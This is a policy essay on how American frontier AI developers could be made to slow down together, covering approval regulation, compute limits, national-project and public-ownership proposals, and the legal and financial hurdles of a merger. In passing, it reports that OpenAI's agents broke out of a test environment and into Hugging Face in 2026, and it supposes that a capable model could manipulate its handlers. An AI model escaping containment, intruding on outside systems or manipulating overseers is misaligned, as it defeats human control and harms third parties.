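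None of these requirements would let a state order every developer to pause. California can enforce a company's promise to pause if the company included it in its published framework, but the company also writes the exceptions. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI would add federal testing before public release. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but it could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The tests would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. The plan would give the public better information about each model, but the company would still decide how long to wait.

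### Permission before training and release

Under approval regulation, a company cannot sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator agrees that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US procedure for approving new types of aircraft. A developer planning a very large training run would first need authorization, which would depend on the developer's security and its estimates of how capable the model would become. While the model trained, the regulator would list the conditions for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the results satisfied the regulator.

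Amodei's November proposals go in this direction. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block unsafe models.

Such a threshold can produce a joint slowdown even if the companies stop on different days. Suppose every American company must do the same 4 months of safety work as A before going beyond A's current level. A stops immediately. B continues for 1.5 months, reaches that level and then must also stop for 4 months. A restarts at month 4 and B at month 5.5, so A is again 1.5 months ahead. F still gains 4 months on A, as it does when A and B stop together, but B never has to stop while it is behind A.

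This depends on having a test that shows whether the safety work is adequate. *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main difficulties. Aircraft regulators can draw on decades of crashes and test flights, but nobody has certified a system smarter than its makers. If regulators choose a test that companies can pass without solving the safety problem, the companies will all move on too early.

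Amodei also proposes a simpler rule based on time. Companies could not use a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, with an exception for safety research. The wait Amodei proposes for all companies is four to six times as long, which suggests how much competition shortens the wait a company will impose on itself alone.

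A fixed wait is easy to understand but may be too long for one model and too short for another. It would also use up part of the national lead. If Chinese developers didn't wait, two successive 90-day delays could shrink the lead by up to 6 months, which is about all of it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could continue their research with older models.

### Limiting computing power

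The government could instead limit how much computing power each company uses for training. Felstead notes that a single manufacturer, TSMC, has a near monopoly on advanced chips, so officials could find out fairly easily who owns large numbers of them. It is harder to know how companies use the chips, because the same data center can serve customers, test safety measures or train a more capable model. *Certified Safe* recommends more research on ways to track and detect how chips are used.

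Officials would also have to revise a limit regularly, because better methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. They would also have to decide how to divide the total among companies. Equal shares would help smaller companies catch up with the leader, which could make the race closer, while shares based on current use would preserve the leader's advantage. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense, but using it to hold back research would be as untested as using section 708 for a pause.

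### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply. It adds that strict rules could hurt open-source models, which may be the main long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that the leading companies would write the rules and keep others out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed to slow it down. He objects to letting the industry police itself.

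The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks lawmakers to exempt companies that are not at the frontier, and OpenAI would also limit mandatory tests to the most capable models. This would protect a startup that builds products with someone else's model. It would do less for one that hopes to overtake Anthropic, because the rules would apply as soon as it came close. But the cost of safety tests may not be what stops such a company from competing, since it would need enormous sums anyway. *Certified Safe* predicted in 2024 that a single training run would cost a billion dollars by 2027.

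The threshold example shows that the critics are partly right. A still leads by 1.5 months after both companies have done the safety work. If A had to share its results, B could finish sooner and A's lead would shrink, but A would have less reason to do the work first. The details of a federal law also matter. OpenAI wants it to replace state laws on the same risks, which would prevent states from going further. Amodei's version offers established companies less protection, because he wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and says that following the rules should not shield companies from lawsuits.

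A rule that benefits Anthropic can still make the race safer, so it is more useful to ask whether officials can enforce the rule against Anthropic when the company disagrees.

### Who is bound, who can check and who decides to restart

The remedies differ most in who can end the slowdown.

| Remedy | Does it bind every American frontier developer? | Can others see cheating? | Who decides when to resume? |
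|---|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary pauses | No | Only if the company lets outsiders look | Each company |
| Agreement with an antitrust waiver | Only those that join | Yes, if evaluators have full access | The members, perhaps with government approval |
| State disclosure laws | Yes, if they are large and operate there | Partly, through reports | Each company, as there is no required pause |
| OpenAI's federal plan | Yes | Partly, through tests and audits | Each company |
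| Approval before training and release | Yes | Yes, if inspectors can see internal models | The regulator |
| Limits on computing power | Yes | Chips are easier to see than their use | The government |

Only the last two would bind every American company and take the decision to resume away from them. Both would require an act of Congress or an unusually broad use of emergency powers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and might pass a bill, though the White House may resist it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently.

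Cheating would be hardest to detect inside the companies. If approval applied only to public releases, a company could use an unapproved model internally to design the next one, and the race would continue even though customers saw a slowdown. *Certified Safe* therefore lists unauthorized internal use among the main obstacles, and it recommends supervising development from the beginning.

A regulator may also be under pressure to let companies restart too soon. The 1938 law that first required evidence of safety for new drugs gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject one. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug caused birth defects. An AI regulator with a short deadline and too few experts could approve models because it ran out of time. It would also answer to a government that may care more about the race with China than about safety. If officials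 in a common system let work resume too early, all the companies can restart at once, including those that would have preferred to wait.

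## Proposals for a single national project, and whether it would put safety first

Companies bound by the same rules are still rivals, and each has a reason to hurry as soon as a regulator lets work resume. A single national project would leave no domestic rivals. People who propose one often call it a "Manhattan Project", after the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, but they use the name for very different plans, some of which would not merge the companies.

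### Plans to make development safer

Samuel Hammond proposed an early version of such a project in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture led by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and collaborate on alignment, but remain separate businesses. The rules for each piece of work would depend on how dangerous it was.

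| Tier | Work it covers | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Using or extending existing models, including nearly all commercial products | Companies carry on as before |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model in 2023 | Companies disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights secret |
| Red | The largest and most dangerous training runs | Companies work only in secure data centers that the government owns, under official oversight |

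The red tier could solve the problem in the two-gap example. If A and B both need the government's data centers for their next models, officials can make B wait while A finishes its safety work. The two companies would still compete for customers with their existing models, which is much less dangerous than racing to build new ones.

However, Hammond did not intend to slow AI down. He wanted the government to pay for models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that researchers could study dangerous behavior years before it reached commercial products. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, compared with $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. He admitted that such a program might reach superintelligence by accident, but he preferred to find that out under controlled conditions. His proposed data centers would have no connection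 to outside networks, so they would be harder to escape than the test environment OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026. But a capable enough model might still manipulate the people working with it.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest a narrower project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single body would do all the pretraining and safety testing, but it would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and sell the results. Hadshar and Davidson are skeptical of centralization and offer this design mainly as a way to limit a single project's power.

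The arrangement would end the race to pretrain larger models, but companies could still race to adapt them. Adapting them can evidently be dangerous enough to stop, since OpenAI's August pause concerned reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Companies that start from the same base model would also probably be more evenly matched than they are now, which would give each more reason to rush. To prevent this, the single body would need the power to limit how much further companies could train the models it gave them.

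### Plans to win the race

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. In November 2024, its top recommendation was that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The purpose was to outpace China, according to *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024). The Commission proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI companies, along with a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for scarce supplies. It stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies, according to the press report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*.

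This plan would do little to support the safe-racing argument. Contracts would give A and B more money to spend on speed without giving either a reason to wait for the other. Their race might speed up unless the government made cooperation a condition of payment.

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness forecasts a national project in which the AI companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the large cloud computing companies. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the project, and the Senate would ideally confirm its most senior officials. Companies could sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period was over.

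Aschenbrenner wanted such a project both to beat China and to make development safer. He imagined its leaders having to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety results, just as spies reported that China had stolen the current model. He thought regulators would be too slow for such decisions and commercial pressure would distort a company's judgment. He was not confident that a government project would handle them well either, but thought the alternative was worse.

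In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn against a similar project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default if developers build it soon. In their scenario, the government might nationalize the companies, form a partnership with them or start its own project. The government could attract other developers with money, computing power and help with security, or force them to join, and it would block projects that stayed outside. It would then try to gain a military advantage large enough to control AI development everywhere.

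They rate how severe four risks would be in this scenario and in one like the present, where companies compete under light regulation.

| Risk | Competing companies, light regulation | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | High | Low |
| War | Medium | High |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or another bad outcome that nobody can reverse | Medium | High |

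These ratings are judgments, and the first row follows largely from how hard Barnett and Scher think alignment is. If merging the companies gains an extra six months, that could be enough if alignment needs only that long, but the project will still fail if alignment needs decades of research. Even on their view, a merger has one advantage, because a government that decided to halt AI would have fewer developers to stop.

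### Public ownership

The calls for public ownership in 2026 were largely about who should profit from AI. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a large stake in every major AI company. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office describes a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock. The Next Web (2026) reports that the tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or more than $1,000 for every American.

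In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wanted the public to have a direct role in deciding how the technology develops, as well as a share of the profits. His office says Americans must be able to slow the technology down. Shortly before he introduced the bill, PYMNTS reported that it would give the government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board.

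OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own suggestions for public funds, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. Companies can evidently accept the idea of sharing some of their wealth without agreeing to slow down or stop competing.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) goes further, but its proposal applies only if the companies fail financially. (This Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) The government would split each company in two. Its research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, supervised by Congress. Its data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities, often under local or regional ownership. Employees would receive civil service pay, and those who objected could leave.

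They want the public laboratories to work on useful products instead of AGI and to limit training according to its cost and public benefit. This would slow two of the most advanced developers, but Google and other private companies could continue. Google might even speed up by hiring researchers who didn't want a pay cut. But if investors had lost faith in the whole industry, the race might have slowed before the government took over.

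| Proposal | Owner | Who directs the work | What happens to the companies | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond | Government owns the secure data centers | A civilian agency, for high-risk work | They stay separate and keep low-risk work | Safety |
| One body for pretraining, from Forethought | Left open | The body, for pretraining only | They adapt and sell its models | Less racing without too much concentrated power |
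| The Commission | Private companies | Companies, with government as a customer | They stay separate and receive contracts | Beating China |
| Aschenbrenner | Possibly a joint venture | National security officials | They merge and later sell civilian products | Beating China and safety |
| National project described by Barnett and Scher | Left open | Government | It absorbs or blocks them | Military advantage |
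| Senator Sanders | Public and private shareholders | Company boards, with public votes | They stay separate | Sharing wealth and control |
| Schneier and Sanders | Public | Public managers under Congress | OpenAI and Anthropic become public, others continue | Public benefit |

### Would shareholdings stop the companies competing?

A fund that owned half of every company would have less reason than other investors to care which of them won. When one company took a customer from another, the fund would gain on one holding roughly what it lost on the other. But the fund wouldn't run the companies, and their executives and private shareholders would still do better if their own company won.

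Taking half of the stock wouldn't weaken that incentive much. Private owners would receive half as much whether their company won the race or came second, so the ratio between the two payoffs would stay the same. The windfall clause in the Armstrong game works differently because it gives a losing company part of the winner's profits, whereas Sanders's bill would give that share to the public.

The fund's votes could matter more than its ownership, but it might hold less than half of them. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which criticizes the bill, companies would have to pay the tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the public to own half of it. If it issued only 50, the public would own a third.

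Equal representation on the board would also make it easier for the public's directors to block a decision than to make one. If a company needed its board's approval for every large training run, they could stop the next run by voting against it. If executives could start a run without approval, the public's directors would need the support of at least one other director to stop it. The commission could pause all the companies together by using these votes the same way at each one, but it would need to know what each company was building, and its members would have to want a pause.

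Voters who had become used to the dividend might oppose safety measures that would cost them money, as private investors might. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, it would pay out $350 billion a year. If a long pause reduced the companies' value by a fifth, the annual payout would fall by $70 billion, or about $200 for every American.

Public shareholdings alone would probably not stop companies from racing. They could help if the law also gave directors representing the public a vote on training and a duty to consider safety.

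### Without a domestic rival

A full merger would put the work of both A and B under one management. Forethought expects this to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation might have reduced racing between companies even without a merger.

Rivalry within a single project is probably a smaller problem than rivalry between companies. Two team leaders may compete for chips and promotion, but they have a common superior who can stop both, and neither team goes out of business if the other finishes first. Whether the superior would want to stop them, however, depends on what the project is for.

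Fudenberg and Koh don't model a merger, but their framework can show why this matters. In the earlier example, two firms could get stuck racing at a hazard between 5 and 10 percent a year, although both would do better by pacing. Suppose a merged company's profits grow by 10 percent a year at full speed and 5 percent when it paces, as each firm's profits did when the two moved together. The merged company would pace at any hazard above 5 percent, because it doesn't need another firm to pace too.

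The merged company would still race if the hazard were below 5 percent. A government that also wanted military power might value each year's progress twice as much as the company did. It would then race until the hazard reached 10 percent, the same level at which two separate companies could no longer remain stuck in a race. In this example, the higher value the government places on progress cancels the whole benefit of the merger.

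A merger would also end competition on safety. Forethought points out that rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have tested each other's models. Companies may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would have no domestic competitor with the skill and motivation to point out its mistakes.

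The evidence that customers reward safety is weaker. GPT-6 Astra was in heavy demand less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers may care more when an unsafe model harms them directly, but so far researchers and public criticism seem to drive most of the competition on safety. A national project could preserve some of this pressure by admitting outside evaluators, though secrecy would make that harder.

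### Fewer attempts to build a dangerous system

One reply to Forethought is that several developers are more dangerous than one, even if they don't race. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of building a misaligned system that causes a catastrophe, one project carries a 5 percent risk and five carry about 23 percent. On this view, a country should have as few projects as possible and let each proceed only after careful checks. But one project that builds five such systems takes the same total risk as five projects that build one each, so a merger lowers this risk only if it also reduces the number of such systems built.

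More projects also mean more chances to find a reliable way to align AI systems. If each developer has a 40 percent chance of success, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of five independent developers succeeds, but only a 1 percent chance that all of them do. Five projects would be better than one if a single success could rescue everyone, but worse if a single failure could ruin everyone. One success might be enough if the developer shared its method or convinced the government to stop the others.

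These figures exaggerate both effects, because companies that hire from each other and use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together. The answer could also change over time. While mistakes are limited and reversible, it is useful to try different approaches, and one careful company can show the others that a safer method works commercially. Once a system could cause an irreversible disaster, each additional attempt is much more dangerous. This favors an arrangement like Hammond's, in which companies experiment separately with weaker models but need permission for the most dangerous ones.

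### A longer lead over China

Pooling computing power might give the United States more time, because a single project could use most of the country's chips for one training run. Forethought notes that this speedup could reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead has more room to slow down later.

China might also speed up by pooling its own chips, perhaps faster and more effectively than the United States. Forethought lists other effects that could slow the American project, including bureaucracy, less innovation and Chinese attempts to hinder it, such as by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

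Suppose the United States starts 6 months ahead of F, the foreign developer. A month of progress means what either side achieves in a month at its original speed. The American project runs for a year and then stops for safety work.

| | American speed | F's speed | American lead after a year, in months of progress | Time F needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 months |
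| Merger, and F doesn't respond | 1.5 | 1 | 12 | 12 months |
| Merger, and F speeds up equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 months |
| Merger with more bureaucracy, and F speeds up | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 months |

In the third row, the United States is as far ahead as it would have been without the merger, but it could stop for less time before F caught up, because F is moving faster. The project can therefore speed up American research and still leave less time for safety. Both sides would also reach more dangerous capabilities sooner.

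Forethought's best guess is that centralization would intensify the race with China. That guess might be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond, which is plausible if Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage is right. A secret project might also reduce the drafting effect, because China would have fewer American models to learn from. But if Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, announcing an American Manhattan Project could persuade them to start pursuing it.

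### Security against theft

A longer lead is useless if China can steal the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the claim helps explain why some people think security alone justifies a government project.

Aschenbrenner argues that a private company probably can't protect itself once stealing its model weights becomes a top priority for Chinese intelligence. It would need to vet and constantly monitor its staff, work in facilities built for state secrets and physically defend its data centers, all with help from the American intelligence services.

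Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, other things being equal. It would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and better access to government expertise. Suppose spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's models. If they must instead split their efforts among three companies, with an independent 33 percent chance at each, they have a 70 percent chance of stealing from at least one. The chance at each company would have to fall to about 21 percent for the three together to be as safe as the single project.

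This calculation assumes that all three companies have equally valuable models. China would gain less by stealing from the company in last place, but not much less if the companies are only a few weeks or months apart.

A single project might also attract more serious attacks, and earlier, before its defenses were ready. It could even be easier to infiltrate if it grew very large, since every additional employee and building gives spies another opportunity. And the government could protect several companies without merging them, by providing security or requiring it. Companies would have a strong reason to meet even a demanding standard if they couldn't sell their models otherwise.

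Forethought therefore thinks that centralization is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. A criminal group or small state may give up when a model becomes harder to steal, but China has enormous resources and would want this model more than any other. Stopping weaker thieves does less to support the safe-racing argument, because the national lead depends on keeping the model from China. Since the government could set a strict security standard for separate companies, the risk of theft is a stronger argument for state involvement than for a merger.

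### Provoking an attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) object in *Superintelligence Strategy* to any attempt by one country to monopolize advanced AI. They imagine the Commission's project as a compound in the American desert, supplied with chips under the Defense Production Act. Many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China could see the site by satellite and attack it before the project succeeded.

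The Commission's proposal, as the press described it, concerned contracts and funding, so the compound is partly the paper's invention. But the paper's main argument doesn't depend on the compound. It argues that China would be at the mercy of the United States if the American project succeeded, and would also be in danger if the project failed and the Americans lost control of their AI. Either result would give China a reason to stop the project.

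A rival country could start with espionage and secret tampering, then move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally to missiles. Building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and insiders and hackers could still attack it. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect every major power to face the same threat. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war, and they think it could delay superintelligence.

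The argument is about how powerful a project becomes, so it also applies to private companies. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect a rival state to disable any AI project it finds unacceptably dangerous. In the Intelligence Rising games, a race between private companies could also provoke an attack, so keeping the companies separate would not remove the danger.

A single national project might increase the risk of an attack. A government that announces a race for dominance makes its intentions clear, and an attacker could stop the country's whole program by disabling one organization. But a government that fully controlled development could also offer inspections or promise to stop at a certain point, and China might find that promise easier to believe than one from several competing companies. The risk would depend largely on whether the project was racing to build something China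 feared.

Barnett and Scher think the standoff would be stable only if countries could see each other's progress and reliably sabotage it. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium in a standoff, lower than for a national project, but they rate the risk of war as high for both.

### Who would order the pause?

Even a project with a long lead and good security has to be willing to stop. Forethought warns that centralization could make stopping politically harder. If Congress creates a project to beat China, a director who pauses it will have to explain why the project is giving up part of the lead that Congress paid for.

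The current administration would probably make the problem worse, given that Trump opposes slowing down and given the lack of concern for alignment that Rendall and colleagues noted. Aschenbrenner, who wrote before Trump returned to office, said the country would need a government project whoever was in power. He expected such a project to use some of its lead to work on safety, but that depends on the people in charge wanting to.

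A national project under presidential control could take away the companies' freedom to slow down without the president's permission. In 2026, OpenAI shelved a model it had expected to sell and Anthropic postponed its next one, even though the president opposed slowing down. In such a project, those decisions would have belonged to him or to a director he could probably replace.

Officials were sometimes at least as cautious as the companies. They delayed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because of what the models could do. Those delays restricted access to finished models but did not stop anyone from developing better ones. An administration can restrict who uses a powerful system and still want to build the next one quickly.

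A merger therefore makes the result depend much more on one set of leaders. In the two-gap example, cautious leaders could use up to 6 months for safety work, but leaders who refused to stop would use none, which is worse than the 1.5 months that A could take alone.

Congress could try to reduce this dependence when creating the project. Barnett and Scher suggest that civilian advisers, public input and cautious leaders might make a project less inclined to race, and they want it to decide in advance which warning signs should make it stop. Writing those warning signs into law, and having outside evaluators judge when they have appeared, would protect a director who wanted to pause. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 could insist on such terms, but Trump could veto them, and his term lasts until January 2029. Aschenbrenner expected the intelligence explosion to be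 under way by about then, so the administration least inclined to pause could choose the project's leaders.

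## What law, money and history say about carrying out a merger

A single national project would require combining the companies, and their owners might refuse. To force a merger, a president would need legal authority, a great deal of money and the researchers' cooperation.

### What the president can already order

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defense, and to fill it before other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could use these powers to make Anthropic train a model for the military or to reserve part of a data center. It would have to pay for the work, and the company would stay privately owned.

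The act might still produce something close to a merger. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that if the government claimed enough of the country's computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies could then join the project or give up frontier work. A literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but she notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. For example, before controlling the civilian market for chips, the president would have to find that chips were scarce and essential to defense, and that he couldn't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market.

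The original act of 1950 also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. A separate law on military conscription still lets him take over a plant, but only if its owner has refused a priority order for the armed forces. Congress also wrote that law for things like munitions, so it would be a weak basis for taking over a whole industry.

### Why Truman lost the steel mills

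In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and he feared the army would run short of weapons. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three.

Two laws allowed seizures under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. Truman relied instead on his general powers as president and commander in chief. The majority held that only Congress could authorize the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected a similar power over labor disputes in 1947. The strike went ahead and lasted 53 days.

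Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized OpenAI today would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress ended the general power to requisition. The president's lawyers could argue that superintelligence is a graver emergency than a strike, but Truman made a similar argument during a war and lost.

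The steel case took eight weeks. If a court took that long to return the AI companies to their owners, the government would have disrupted frontier AI development in the United States for about as long as the leading company usually keeps its lead.

### What Congress would have to authorize

To survive in court, a merger would therefore need an act of Congress. The act would have to let a public body take the companies' shares or their AI divisions, and provide the money, because the government can spend only what Congress appropriates. A 1945 law also forbids agencies to acquire a corporation to act as an arm of government unless Congress specifically allows it. If the merged developer stayed private, it would need protection from antitrust suits. Congress would also have to ban or license frontier training outside the project, or a new domestic rival could appear.

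The same act could specify who may stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models. If the board existed only by presidential order, the president could overrule or abolish it.

Such an act is unlikely soon. When asked directly in October 2026, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading companies, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

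### The price

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually interpret this as the property's market value on the day the government takes it.

CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.63 trillion on December 3, 2026, when its shares reached $122.18. A buyer would probably have to pay more than that for the whole company. Two weeks earlier, The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued it at about $2 trillion, even though the shares were cheaper. The reports seem to count different numbers of shares. The Korea Times says the seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at $83 a share. That implies about 18 billion shares in total, which would be worth about $2.2 trillion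 at the December price. CNA's figure implies only about 13 billion shares, perhaps because it leaves out those that employees and investors have a right to receive later, for which they would also want compensation in a merger.

OpenAI has no public share price, but investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, up from $852 billion in March, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which relied on unnamed sources. Together the two companies would cost between $2.9 trillion and $3.5 trillion, compared with roughly $5.2 trillion in federal revenue in fiscal 2025.

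The government could borrow the money and would own valuable companies in return. But investors pay these prices because they expect the companies to keep building better models quickly. A government that bought the companies to slow their work would be paying for growth it intended to give up.

The bill would also depend heavily on timing. Anthropic's shares rose 65 percent in eight days, from a low of $73.85 on November 25. Even with the smaller number of shares, that rise adds more than $600 billion to the bill. The government couldn't easily lower it by announcing a takeover and waiting for the share price to fall, because courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the planned taking. The government would also inherit Anthropic's nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. A merged project might want that computing power, but if it preferred to pause, it would have to keep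 paying or negotiate an exit.

Taking temporary control of a company can also cost the government money. During the Second World War, the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it compensate one mine's owner for operating losses.

### Taking a laboratory out of Google

The government could buy Anthropic by buying its shares. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own to buy, because it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its models run on chips that Google designs, in data centers that also serve Google's other businesses, and Google has built the models into its search engine and other products. To separate the laboratory from Google, someone would have to decide which staff, chips, code and data belonged to it. Alphabet could then demand payment for what it lost and for damage to its remaining business. Buying all of Alphabet would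 avoid that division, but the government would also acquire a search engine, YouTube and the Android phone system.

Google DeepMind's London headquarters would make a merger harder. An American law could force Alphabet to hand over its models' weights and its data centers in the United States, but it couldn't transfer the London staff to an American project against their will. British law also lets ministers block acquisitions that threaten national security, and it specifically covers AI. Britain could therefore demand a share in the project in return for its cooperation.

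If the London researchers found another employer with enough chips, the United States would have turned part of a domestic competitor into a foreign one. In the two-gap example, B would have joined the project only formally, and some of its best people would be working for a developer that no American rule could stop.

### Would the researchers stay?

The US government can buy a company but can't make its employees stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within days. The episode shows that researchers can leave as a group, but they had an offer to do the same work for another rich company, so it is weaker evidence of whether they would leave a government project that controlled most of the chips.

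Pay would be a difficulty. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, far below what leading researchers earn, although a private contractor could pay more. Compensating employees for their shares could also make it easier for them to leave, because they would receive the cash at once. The government might then have to pay them bonuses to stay. A secret project would have trouble employing researchers from abroad, since security clearances normally require American citizenship.

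Support for the project would depend largely on its purpose. Some of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing might prefer a public project that put safety first. Futurism quotes Altman as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Researchers who joined companies to avoid military work would probably be less supportive of a project under the Pentagon.

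Starting a new company abroad is possible but slow. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and released their first Claude model in March 2023. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and it soon produced capable models but has not led the field. A new company would now need enormous computing power, and the US government could block exports of the best chips.

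It could not stop people from using what they know. A group that left would probably damage the national lead more by joining an existing foreign developer, which would already have chips and staff, than by founding a new one. Investors from the United Arab Emirates have helped fund OpenAI and might pay well for such a team.

### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States has taken over competing companies before. By late 1917, wartime traffic had jammed the railways in the East. The companies had tried to coordinate through a voluntary board, but each still wanted to keep profitable traffic on its own lines, and antitrust law discouraged them from pooling it. On December 26, President Wilson announced that the government would run the railways, and it took control two days later.

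He could act so quickly because Congress had given him the power in 1916. In March 1918 Congress set the compensation, an annual rent based on each company's average operating income over three years. The companies kept ownership of their property, and a federal administration ran the lines largely as one system for 26 months before returning them.

Officials sent freight by shorter routes, had railroads share terminals and ordered standard locomotives. Congestion eased during 1918, but costs rose faster than income, and taxpayers lost about $1.1 billion. The safety record was mixed. The administration ran accident-prevention campaigns across the system and deaths fell in 1919, though traffic fell too. One of the worst train wrecks in American history also happened under federal control, when two trains collided head-on near Nashville in July 1918, killing about 100 people.

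This is the most encouraging case for a merger, because a government that already had the authority coordinated rivals within days and didn't have to buy them. But AI researchers could resign or move to London, whereas railway tracks stayed in place, and officials already knew how to run a railway safely, which they don't yet know for advanced AI. The rent would also be hard to copy, because a company that spends most of its income on growth may have no past profits to base it on. And the government could return the railways in 1920 much as it had taken them, whereas an AI company returned after 26 months might have models several generations old.

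### The Manhattan Project's contractors

The Army created the Manhattan Project as a new program rather than a merger of competing companies, since no company sold atomic bombs. It hired contractors to run parts of the project. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after General Leslie Groves took command.

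The contractors sometimes made the work more careful. Physicists thought the first large reactor at Hanford needed about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers left room for 2,004. The reactor unexpectedly shut itself down in September 1944, and the extra channels let it reach full power. Aschenbrenner's plan to hire the companies as contractors could preserve this kind of outside judgment. Other work was less careful, and two Los Alamos physicists died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946.

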